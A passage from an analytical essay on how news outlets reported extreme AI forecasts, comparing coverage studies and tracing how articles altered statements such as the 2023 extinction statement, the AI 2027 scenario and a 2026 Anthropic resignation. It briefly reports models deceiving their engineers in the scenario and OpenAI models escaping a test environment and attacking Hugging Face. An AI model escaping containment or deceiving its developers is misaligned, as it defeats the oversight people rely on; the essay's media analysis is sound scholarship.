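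Disappointment was more common than either. The *New York Times* described Watson, which IBM had once promoted as revolutionary, as a lesson in hubris. On 29 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that AI didn't always live up to the hype. Such articles may have been accurate about the products of the day, but Vicsek and colleagues argue that constant attention to present limitations can suggest to readers that the future will be much the same. They didn't test this on readers. If they are right, newspapers could make an extreme forecast seem implausible without mentioning it.

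The year's coverage fits poorly with the claim that newspapers turn extinction into a story about jobs, because these three newspapers hardly mentioned mass unemployment either.

Overall, benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The balance depended heavily on whom the journalist cited:

| Sources cited in the article | Mainly costs | Neither dominant | Mainly benefits | Articles |
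|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 30.3% | 18.7% | 51.0% | 155 |
| Expert, programmer or researcher outside a company | 34.3% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 134 |
| Former company employee | 56.3% | 12.5% | 31.3% | 32 |
| Government or politician | 62.9% | 22.9% | 14.3% | 35 |
| Activist | 87.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 8 |
| Only people invested in the AI product discussed | 21.2% | 7.7% | 71.2% | 52 |
| Invested people and others | 32.2% | 21.7% | 46.1% | 115 |
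| Only others, or nobody | 70.7% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 41 |

The first five rows overlap because one article can cite several kinds of people, but each article appears only once in the last three. "Invested" includes both the company selling the product and university researchers who work on it. Journalists cited activists in only eight articles, too few to conclude much from that figure.

A journalist who has already decided to write a critical article will look for critics, so an article's sources don't necessarily determine its tone. Some journalists supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in AI, 38 percent in the *New York Times* still focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

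The pattern of positive coverage in articles that quote company leaders may not hold for extreme forecasts. Company people in this sample mostly promoted their products, but by May 2023 the *Telegraph* was reporting that the head of OpenAI had asked American senators to regulate AI because it might cause a catastrophe.

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, found a similar emphasis on AI's uses and limits in a wider range of newspapers. They coded 1,588 articles published between 14 November 2020 and 17 November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries, the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The most common frame was progress, at 35.5 percent, which mostly meant AI as a practical help. Scientific and technical uncertainty, which includes AI's flaws, came second at 16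 percent. Economic consequences, including job losses, made up 13 percent, and most of those passages were optimistic.

Their codebook suits the question of domestication better than the others do, because it separates extinction from job losses and from practical harms such as loss of privacy. Extinction belongs to the negative side of a "boon and bane" frame, in which AI overrules humans and possibly wipes them out. The positive side presents AI as a cure-all. The negative side also includes articles that merely portray AI as creepy, so its total is not a count of extreme forecasts alone. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric speakers, while citizens, interest groups and experts from outside science leaned towards the apocalyptic side.

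### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from widely read English-language outlets, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage of AI rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and the articles associated AI more closely with dangers and risks.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) covers the same twelve months in ten American and European newspapers. It counts 273 headlines about AI before the launch and 1,409 after it. Positive sentiment fell by 26 percent and negative sentiment rose by 59 percent. Because the newspapers and the method stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that the period itself makes a difference. Coverage could therefore have been cautious about AI's limits in early 2022 and alarmed in early 2023.

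Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from between 1 January and 30 May 2023. The number per month rose from 38 to 195. They assigned 37 percent of the headlines to a theme they called "Impending Danger", 26 percent to explanation and 13 percent to the positive capabilities of AI. They concluded that the press often sensationalised AI.

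Roe and Perkins's 37 percent for impending danger includes both near-term concerns and extreme forecasts. Their examples include the *Daily Mail*'s "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", which is about a near-term concern, and the *Independent*'s "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'", which mentions an extreme forecast. Roe and Perkins count the two together and give no separate totals, so the figure would have been the same if newspapers had turned every warning about extinction into an equally frightening headline about jobs.

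The headline about Musk is also hard to classify. It keeps the word "annihilation" but, oddly, makes the possible end of humanity background to news about a new chatbot. This isn't domestication, because the danger hasn't become a more familiar one.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes both the lull and the boom. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, which summarises their study, the three newspapers often portrayed AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. The researchers call this "open-ended technological inevitability". All three also expressed existential fears about AI by comparing it with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

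Such comparisons make AI familiar without making the danger seem smaller. But a story can convey the size of a danger and still change what readers think anyone can do about it. People who forecast that AI may escape human control often want companies to slow down or stop. If AI is inevitable, stopping isn't an option, and only adaptation and regulation remain. In a related criticism, Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

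### Why some studies find sensationalism and others caution

The launch of ChatGPT explains some of the disagreement between these studies, but not all of it.

Roe and Perkins studied headlines, while Vicsek and colleagues studied whole articles. Editors use headlines to attract readers, and a headline has no room for the doubts and second opinions that may follow in the text. An article with "annihilation" in its headline could be sober from the second paragraph on, so a study of headlines would count it as danger while a study of full texts might count it as balanced. None of these studies coded the headlines and texts of the same articles separately, so they can't show how much of the gap this explains.

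Findings also depend on which outlets are studied. In the sample from 2021–22, costs dominated in 50 percent of the *Washington Post*'s articles but only 27 percent of the *Wall Street Journal*'s. Nguyen and Hekman found *Wired* and *Gizmodo* slightly more positive than the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. In Britain in early 2023, "Impending Danger" accounted for half of the *Daily Star*'s headlines and 32 percent of the *Guardian*'s. The tabloids were not consistently higher than the serious newspapers, since *The Times* reached 47 percent and the *Daily Mail* only 29 percent. The counts are small, with 42 headlines from the *Daily Star* and about 30 from the *Daily Mail*, so a few stories could change the order.

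Researchers and journalism organisations define "hype" in different ways. Vicsek and colleagues define it as extremely positive claims about AI combined with rising coverage, which excludes articles predicting human extinction. They recognise this gap and recommend that future researchers include "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on catastrophe. They left it out because they found few references to existential risk in their sample, though they suspect that coverage after ChatGPT amplified such stories. The Pulitzer Center (2025), which supports journalism, also uses "AI hype" for enthusiasm without a practical view of the limitations and ethical problems. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as the product of a system of practices in journalism, digital media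 and the technology elite, which would mean that even a carefully worded article could contribute to it.

People can truthfully say both that the press doesn't hype AI and that it exaggerates the risk of catastrophe. Nieman Lab describes how Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, criticises an "AI panic" in which journalists put possible extinction ahead of present problems such as discrimination. It also cites several studies in which negative stories did not dominate coverage overall, so Weiss-Blatt's examples may be real but not typical.

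Some researchers build a judgment about the forecasts into their measurements. *An Alien in the Newsroom* scores headlines on an "AI anxiety" index with nine components. The researchers chose these from a longer list that included AI as the grammatical subject, words about the future or uncertainty, and question marks. The index rose by 61 percent in regional newspapers after ChatGPT and fell by 7 percent in national ones. But the paper defines AI anxiety as a distorted picture of AI, and its example is a warning by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI might destroy civilisation. A newspaper that quoted this warning word for word could score as anxious. The index may be a reasonable measure of how strange and independent AI seems in headlines, but it can't distinguish amplification from accurate reporting of an alarming statement.

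Columbia Journalism Review's examples of alarmist coverage include a headline in which the "Godfather of AI", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, says that AI could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it. The headline attributes the warning to him and keeps the words "could" and "might". Someone who thinks Hinton is wrong can fairly object to the warning, but the newspaper would have exaggerated it only if he had said something milder.

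Software and human coders can classify the tone of the same articles differently. Zai and colleagues had eleven people code their articles, then analysed them again with software. Progress was the most common frame by either method, at 35.5 percent by hand and 29.6 percent by software, but the human coders rated most passages in that frame as favourable, while the software rated most as unfavourable. The software judged tone from combinations of words without accounting for context, so it could misclassify a favourable article about a program that detects tumours early because the article contains "cancer", "disease" and "death".

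The two methods disagreed even more about who was speaking. Hand coding identified 3.2 percent of speakers as politicians and 62.6 percent as journalists, while the software identified 32.8 percent as politicians and 14.6 percent as journalists. The software looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, so it counted politicians whom an article only mentioned and missed journalists who argued in their own voice. (The paper calls the difference between the two sets of figures statistically insignificant, but the test result it reports would be highly significant, so its p-value of 0.22 must be a mistake.) Automated studies such as Nguyen and Hekman's are probably sound on broad topics, but their findings on tone are more doubtful. Older methods like these would also have difficulty detecting a forecast whose meaning had changed between the interview and the article.

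### The familiar concern of the day

The concerns journalists associated with AI changed several times in these years. Job losses were the second most common risk in the American sample from 2009 to 2018 but barely appeared in 2021–22. Part of that drop may come from the wording of the categories, since Chuan and colleagues refer to job losses of any size and Vicsek and colleagues to massive ones. Technical shortcomings were the most common risk in both samples. Bias was first on Nguyen and Hekman's shorter list and appeared in a quarter of the articles from 2021–22. By spring 2023, warnings about jobs were back in British headlines.

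*Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) follows the change into 2024, using 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles, the earliest from October 2019. When journalists wrote about "big data", the fashionable term before AI, they worried mainly about privacy and surveillance. Later articles about AI covered deepfakes, fears of large-scale layoffs and the 2023 Hollywood strike, in which actors and writers resisted the use of AI in their industry. The researchers took no more than about 100 articles from each outlet, so the sample is better evidence of which topics newspapers covered than of how often they covered them.

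Paganoni and Becerra place human extinction within a broader "AI versus human" narrative that was about equally prominent in both languages. They also complain that attention to existential risk drew attention away from AI's existing military uses. So by 2023 or 2024 extinction had become a recognisable newspaper story, appearing alongside stories about deepfakes and layoffs rather than being replaced by them.

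If journalists do replace extreme forecasts with familiar concerns, the concern they choose probably depends on the year. A researcher who looked only for extinction warnings turned into stories about jobs might find some in 2023 and almost none in 2021, when bias or surveillance would have been a more likely substitute. Technical shortcomings, the most common complaint in both American samples, would be an odd substitute, because a journalist who responds to a forecast of superintelligence by pointing out that today's chatbots make silly mistakes is giving readers a reason to doubt the forecast, rather than a smaller danger to worry about.

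## What happened to particular forecasts in the news

None of the newspaper studies compared articles with the statements behind them, so they can't show whether journalists changed a forecast when they reported it. Anyone can make that comparison for a few famous forecasts, and this section discusses individual articles about four of them. These articles aren't a sample, so they show what some journalists did but not how often others did the same.

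### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories, including the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability or date and didn't explain how AI might kill everyone. They also didn't mention jobs or bias, so journalists covering the statement had little to report except extinction.

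Several large outlets reported the statement directly. The *Guardian*'s headline, "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts", closely followed its wording. The BBC's was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". The BBC also quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought current AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause such a disaster and feared that talk of it distracted people from nearer harms. Because the BBC presented these near-term concerns as a critic's objection, readers could distinguish them from the forecast.

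Kevin Roose's report in the *New York Times* ran under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". A line below it compared the deadliness of future AI systems to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. If anything, this comparison understated the signatories' concern, since human extinction would be deadlier than any pandemic in history. It looks like exaggeration because the signatories had compared priorities, not death tolls.

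Some commentary discounted the forecast. Three days after the statement, Matteo Wong argued in an *Atlantic* essay called "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" that warnings of an apocalypse distracted people from harms that AI products were already causing. Like a domesticated report, the essay steered readers towards near-term concerns, but it openly rejected the extinction forecast. Readers still learned that the signatories had warned of extinction, and could decide for themselves whether Wong was right to dismiss it.

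### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, was much harder to report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors and published it through the AI Futures Project, the small non-profit he leads in Berkeley, California. *AI 2027* is a detailed story about the next few years in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its research. During 2027 the agents overtake the best human programmers and then the best AI researchers, and by about the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence.

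The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI systems so that people can follow the systems' reasoning, and a small group of humans stays in charge.

The date is also less definite than the title suggests. The authors later explained that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because it may have well under half of the total probability.

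The scenario also contains near-term material, such as turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026, but Roose didn't build a story around it. Roose's *New York Times* article, "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead", came out the same day as the scenario and opened with AI systems that are smarter than humans, Chinese spies who have stolen American AI secrets, and engineers who discover that their models are deceiving them. It again reported the forecast directly and included criticism, this time from Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who didn't think the forecast was grounded in scientific evidence.

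That summer, the BBC World Service clearly amplified the forecast in *AI 2027* when it introduced a video about it. The introduction described a research paper predicting that AI will go rogue in 2027 and cause human extinction within a decade. *AI 2027* presents this as one of two endings, and not as a certainty. The introduction replaced "could" with "will" and left out the ending in which people survive.

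The scenario got far less coverage in its first week than the 2023 statement had. Some newspapers presumably didn't cover it at all, but confirming that would require searching each newspaper's archive.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the posts in full.

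Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". According to him, staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but tried to reach superintelligence first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic about coordination and thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more viable. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

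Jobs, bias, deepfakes and electricity bills don't come up. If a newspaper had turned these posts into a story about unemployment, the shift to a familiar near-term concern would have been obvious.

Two Anthropic employees soon publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years.

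Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) is a clear example of direct reporting. It mentioned existential risks to humanity in its first sentence, then covered superintelligence, loss of control and Hubinger's estimate. Job losses and electricity bills appeared only towards the end, as reasons for a wider backlash against AI.

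### How one sentence changed

Reporters and editors still altered Coxon's central sentence as they shortened it. Huamani's report for the Associated Press news agency, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), paraphrased it. The headline of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) kept nearly all of it. Two other headlines presented the belief as Coxon's own: *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a commentary in the business magazine *Fortune*, and *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), a news report for the left-wing site Novara Media.

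| Version | Who believes it | What AI could do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | The people building AI | Kill us all | The end of the decade |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, text | The teams building AI | Kill us all | The end of the decade |
| Common Dreams, headline | People inside the company or industry | Kill us all | This decade |
| Huamani, text | Some people working on AI | Threaten human life | The end of the decade |
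| Axios, opening | Three Anthropic researchers | Destroy humans | This decade |
| Forlini, headline | Coxon | Kill us all | 2030 |
| Williamson, headline | Coxon | Kill us all | Within a decade |

The Associated Press version is the mildest. It replaces "the people building AI" with "some" and "kill us all" with a threat to human life, which could also describe a danger to only a few people. This softening is the reverse of amplification and is not one of the five outcomes.

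Williamson's headline more than doubles the time in Coxon's forecast. The end of the decade was three or four years away, while "within a decade" runs to 2036. Hubinger gave the longer time frame, so someone may have mixed up the two men's statements. The text below the headline reports Coxon's words correctly. Axios made the opposite mistake in its opening sentence, which gave all three researchers Coxon's deadline.

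Changing whose belief it was matters, even though Coxon plainly shared his colleagues' fear. Reporters can check what people at AI companies believe, and some did, but nobody can check today whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. According to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), the *New York Times* saw an internal Anthropic chat in which one employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, adds that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". This is good evidence that the belief is common among the company's safety staff, though it isn't a survey, and people who disagreed had less reason to speak up.

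The headline matters even when the text stays the same. Newsday ran the Associated Press story as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and filed it under business. PBS ran it as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and filed it under science. Readers who saw only those headlines couldn't tell whether the dangers were deepfakes or human extinction. *Fortune* gave the story a more dramatic headline about what Coxon had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", although he had split those years between two companies.

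### The missing remedy

News coverage conveyed Coxon's warning better than his proposals. Huamani, The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) all left out the possible ban on more capable models and his optimism about coordination, but Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* quoted the sentence about a ban.

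Forlini based a commentary on the complaint that Coxon never said what anyone should do. She wrote that he named no dangerous projects to shut down, released no internal emails and suggested no new legislation. Much of this is fair, since the posts contain no documents or draft bill, and Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who observed that Coxon revealed no non-public information. But the posts do propose a slowdown by agreement and perhaps a temporary ban, which readers would not learn from Forlini's commentary.

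Of Entman's four parts of a frame, these reports kept the problem and its cause but dropped much of the remedy. A reader could come away as frightened as Coxon without learning why he had some hope.

### Numbers and sources

The Next Web covered Hubinger's 10 percent estimate most carefully, in a way that let readers take it seriously without mistaking it for a finding. It explained that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, that "subjective probabilities on unprecedented events are not measurements", and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. It argued that the estimate was news because of who had made it, whether or not it was correct.

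Even so, the article exaggerated elsewhere. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. The Next Web paraphrased this as the company not being on a path to finding one, which dropped the word "clearly" and turned doubt into a definite claim.

The Next Web didn't name any of the researchers who put the risk lower, and neither Huamani nor The Philadelphia Inquirer named a scientist who disputed it. Huamani quoted a UN human rights official and a senator, and mentioned unnamed skeptics who suspect a sales pitch. The Inquirer quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had just announced that AI more capable than humans "has arrived". The BBC had done better in 2023 by letting Narayanan explain why he thought the danger was remote. Leaving out such views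 gives people who accuse the press of exaggerating doom a reasonable complaint, even about articles that quoted Coxon accurately.

### From the forecast to the forecaster

Within two days, some of the coverage shifted from Coxon's claims to Coxon himself. Crowdfund Insider's *Questions Arise About Anthropic Researcher Who Predicts AI Doom* relayed a report by the website Zero Hedge that he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks, and Elon Musk's comment that it "seems like a setup". The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, argued that Coxon was not senior, lacked an impressive technical background and had clearly joined the company intending to quit.

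His short time at Anthropic is relevant to how well he knew the company, and the headline about three years "at the lab" misled people about how long he had worked there. But his short time there is a weak reason to dismiss the forecast, because Hubinger and Marks had said much the same and both still worked at Anthropic.

Gizmodo discounted the forecast mainly through its tone. A later article suggested reading Coxon's most famous sentence by a campfire with a flashlight under one's chin, and called his message "not-at-all breaking news". It also gave a fair one-sentence summary of his argument about the race between companies. Two coders could reasonably disagree about whether the jokes or the summary mattered more.

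Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), so he no longer gained anything by raising the company's value. This story is also about the speaker's motives, but it removes a reason to discount the forecast instead of adding one.

Amplification was most obvious in opinion writing. In *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, published in a political newsletter, Hopkins (2026) called the danger worse than the Cold War and wrote that nobody has to decide anything once systems improve themselves. But Coxon had described companies deciding to race, and had asked their staff to decide otherwise. Hopkins also called Hubinger the company's "safety chief" and Coxon's "boss", though Hubinger led alignment science and Coxon had worked on pretraining. Newport, a critic of the companies, accused Anthropic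 in an essay's title of threatening to kill billions of people, though its employees had issued a warning rather than a threat.

A subtler exaggeration was Huamani's statement that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg and Axios gave similar figures, but for views, and one person can view a post several times.

### Familiar concerns that helped the forecast spread

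None of these reports retold Coxon's warning as a story about jobs, and the familiar concerns may have helped it reach people. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the backlash against AI had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Lichtenberg argues that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive to the warning. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI in May 2023, the public had no such grievance, but by September 2026 polls found large majorities against new data centres nearby.

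Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the popularity of Coxon's posts is not evidence for or against extinction.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much evidence. Lichtenberg supports them by comparing Coxon with Jan Leike, whose "nearly identical" post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. But in the line Lichtenberg quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That line doesn't forecast extinction, and "it could kill us all" is much easier to share.

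Reporters could also point to an event from that summer, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini called it a tangible example of how AI can go rogue, and the Inquirer and Huamani both mentioned such escapes. Linking the forecast to such an event is anchoring, in the social psychology sense. It doesn't domesticate the forecast, because an AI that breaks out of a test is a small instance of what Coxon feared and not a substitute for it, though it doesn't prove the larger danger.

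By late September journalists were reporting on the media coverage itself. The public radio programme *On the Media* devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), to the dispute. Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the media had left people with few answers.

### Dario Amodei's warning about jobs

A headline about unemployment turns a forecast into a more familiar concern only if the forecaster was warning about something else. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about unemployment itself. He told Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Axios ran the interview as "A white-collar bloodbath", and CNN followed with a report on why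 the leader of an AI company was warning of mass unemployment.

Both were direct reports. The forecaster had stated the near-term concern himself, with a number and a date, so it would have been odd to lead with anything else. "Bloodbath" is a strong word, but Amodei's figures imply that millions of people would lose their jobs.

The press did not tone down Amodei's views in its many headlines about jobs, but only the interview itself shows this. A researcher who knew that Amodei had also signed the extinction statement in 2023 might easily conclude from those headlines, two years later, that the press had toned them down.

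His jobs warning met some of the same resistance from journalists as extinction warnings do. Within days, CNN's Allison Morrow published a column dismissing the predicted "bloodbath" as part of the AI hype machine.

Stories about jobs can exaggerate too. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss*, Conor Smyth, who wrote about the subject for the media watchdog FAIR, accuses the *New York Times*, Axios and several broadcasters of overstating how many jobs AI has taken from new graduates. He thinks the media wanted a sensational story about harm. If he is right, an editor who covers job losses instead of extinction isn't necessarily choosing the more sober story. But Smyth doesn't discuss Amodei's prediction, and exaggerated reports of current job losses wouldn't make a forecast about future ones wrong.

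### Whether a bubble answers the forecast

Journalists also cover AI as a familiar question about share prices. When they ask whether AI is a bubble, they mean whether investors have paid more for AI companies than the companies' future profits will justify.

How dangerous the companies' products may become is a separate question from whether their shares are overpriced. A company's shares can be overpriced because rivals copy its models, because customers keep most of the benefit, or because it borrowed too much to build data centres. If the share price then collapsed, the models would be just as capable as before.

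A simple calculation shows how little a share price reveals about extinction. Suppose a company would be worth $V$ if humanity survives and nothing if AI kills everyone, which has probability $p$. Ignoring everything else, a fair price is

$$P = (1 - p)V$$

If $p$ is 10 percent, the fair price is 0.9$V$. If competition then halves the profits that investors expect, $V$ and the price both halve, while the chance of extinction stays at 10 percent. If instead investors decide that the chance of extinction is 20 percent, the price falls to 0.8$V$, a drop of only 11 percent. Ordinary business news can therefore easily outweigh any effect of extinction risk. Because a greater danger also lowers the price, a fall in AI shares can't by itself show that the danger was exaggerated.

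A crash could still count against some forecasts. If investors sold because AI models had stopped improving, the lack of improvement, not the share price, would be evidence against superintelligence arriving soon. A shortage of money could also delay superintelligence by slowing the construction of data centres. *AI 2027* even includes a stock market that rises 30 percent in 2026, so a bad year for shares would make that detail of the scenario wrong.

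A journalist who answered a warning like Coxon's only with valuations would be replacing an extreme forecast with "it's a bubble." An article that simply reports a market fall doesn't do that, even if it never mentions superintelligence. Business reporters can also keep the forecast while writing about money. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* put the warning in its headline and the company's valuation in its first sentence. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) turned Coxon's resignation into a question about how Anthropic would describe the risk of extinction to the US securities regulator when it sold shares to the public.

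### What a count of these articles would miss

A study that counted mentions of extinction would probably put The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, Gizmodo's campfire joke and Hopkins's newsletter in the same category, though the first reported the forecast, the second made fun of it and the third inflated it. The study might not count Huamani's article, because a search for extinction could easily miss the phrases "threaten human life" and "elude human control".

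Some descriptions of extinction sound like economic news. *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), an extract from a feature that the Society of Environmental Journalists shared, describes an AI that hoards the world's economic resources until people have no food, housing or medicine. Software that sorts sentences by vocabulary could easily classify that description as being about inequality.

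Comparing news reports with the original words also reveals changes that no category in the earlier studies covers, such as leaving out a remedy, lengthening a deadline or dropping the word "clearly". The comparison also separates headlines about Amodei's jobs forecast from headlines that turned a more extreme forecast into a familiar concern. The two kinds would look identical in a table of topics.

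Some of the coverage compared here reported the forecasts directly, some discounted them and some amplified them, but there was no clear case of an extinction warning retold as a story about jobs. That counts against the idea that newspapers do this automatically, but it doesn't show that they rarely do it, because these forecasts were unusually hard to recast as familiar concerns. The 2023 statement was one sentence about extinction, and Coxon's most quotable line was that AI could kill us all. A remark about losing control, made forty minutes into an interview mostly about products and hiring, would be much easier to leave out or soften.

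Sources may also soften some forecasts before journalists hear them. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If so, a newspaper can quote an AI company's leader word for word and still publish something milder than that person believes.

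## Why journalists choose familiar angles

News outlets publish far more stories about jobs, products and present harms than about extinction. At least six explanations are plausible, but most of them don't predict that reporters would turn extreme forecasts into familiar concerns. For example, a reporter who thinks extinction warnings are marketing has a reason to mock or ignore them, but no particular reason to rewrite them as stories about jobs.

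| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| News needs events and facts that reporters can check | Extreme forecasts make the news when somebody resigns or signs a letter, and disappear in between |
| Business and technology desks rely on industry sources | Coverage follows company leaders, whether they are promoting products or warning of extinction |
| Reporters suspect a sales pitch | Discounting, especially of warnings from executives |
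| Past AI predictions failed | Discounting of all bold forecasts, including those about jobs |
| Experts and critics ask for present-day stories | Omission of extreme forecasts, and more stories about bias, surveillance and everyday uses |
| Readers respond to what touches their lives | Domestication |

### Events and checkable facts

Reporters can't check a forecast about 2030, so they look for something connected with it that they can check, such as a layoff, a lawsuit or a faked video. Several journalists were frustrated that Jacob Coxon gave them so little they could check when he resigned from Anthropic. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, wanted "receipts" and quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he described no specific instances of negligence. Three months later, in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, Jennifer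 O'Connell (2026) found it weird that people who issue such warnings never name projects to shut down or individuals to punish.

A whistleblower claims that somebody has done something wrong, so a reporter can reasonably ask for the name of the project and for proof, such as a leaked email. But a forecaster is talking about systems that don't exist yet, so there may be no guilty project to name and no such email. A reporter can test a forecast by asking how the forecaster reached it, what it assumes and how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. Anyone who applies the whistleblower's standard will find nearly every extreme forecast inadequate, whether or not it is sound.

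O'Connell's column also shows how loosely journalists can use the idea of a doomsday warning. Its photo caption describes that week's "doomsday klaxon" as a call from technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). The companies were warning about a security problem with an obvious remedy rather than predicting extinction.

Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who interviewed Coxon, explained why the story lasted. Ramkumar told TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, that others at Anthropic could have distanced themselves from Coxon once the story came out. Instead, one of the company's top scientists publicly agreed with him. Reporters still couldn't check whether AI would kill everyone, but they could now cite a second named insider who thought it might.

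The timing of the coverage is also consistent with reporters waiting for an event. Extinction was in the headlines in spring 2023, after two open letters, and again in September 2026, after a resignation, although the forecasts had changed little. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, Ball found it strange that Coxon's posts drew so much attention when the philosopher Nick Bostrom had given similar warnings in a 2014 book. The attention is less strange if reporters needed an event to report. This explains why forecasts drop out of the news, but not why a journalist would turn one into a story about something else.

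### Who journalists talk to

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), which summarises the study, gives examples ranging from running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. About a third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. (The summary describes the figure as a third of articles, but one of the researchers later described it as a third of sources.)

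Brennen linked these results to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter with one afternoon to write about a new AI system will probably find it easier to reach the company that built the system than an independent scientist who understands it.

The pattern isn't only British. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a Canadian team who found that news outlets covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Nielsen also describes a 2023 review of 30 published studies of AI coverage by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues. Most of these studies found that coverage had increased strongly, was largely positive about AI and framed it in economic terms. The review is much better evidence that business angles are normal than a single study would be, though it can include little research on coverage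 since ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues also found that articles were mostly positive when journalists cited only people with a stake in the product.

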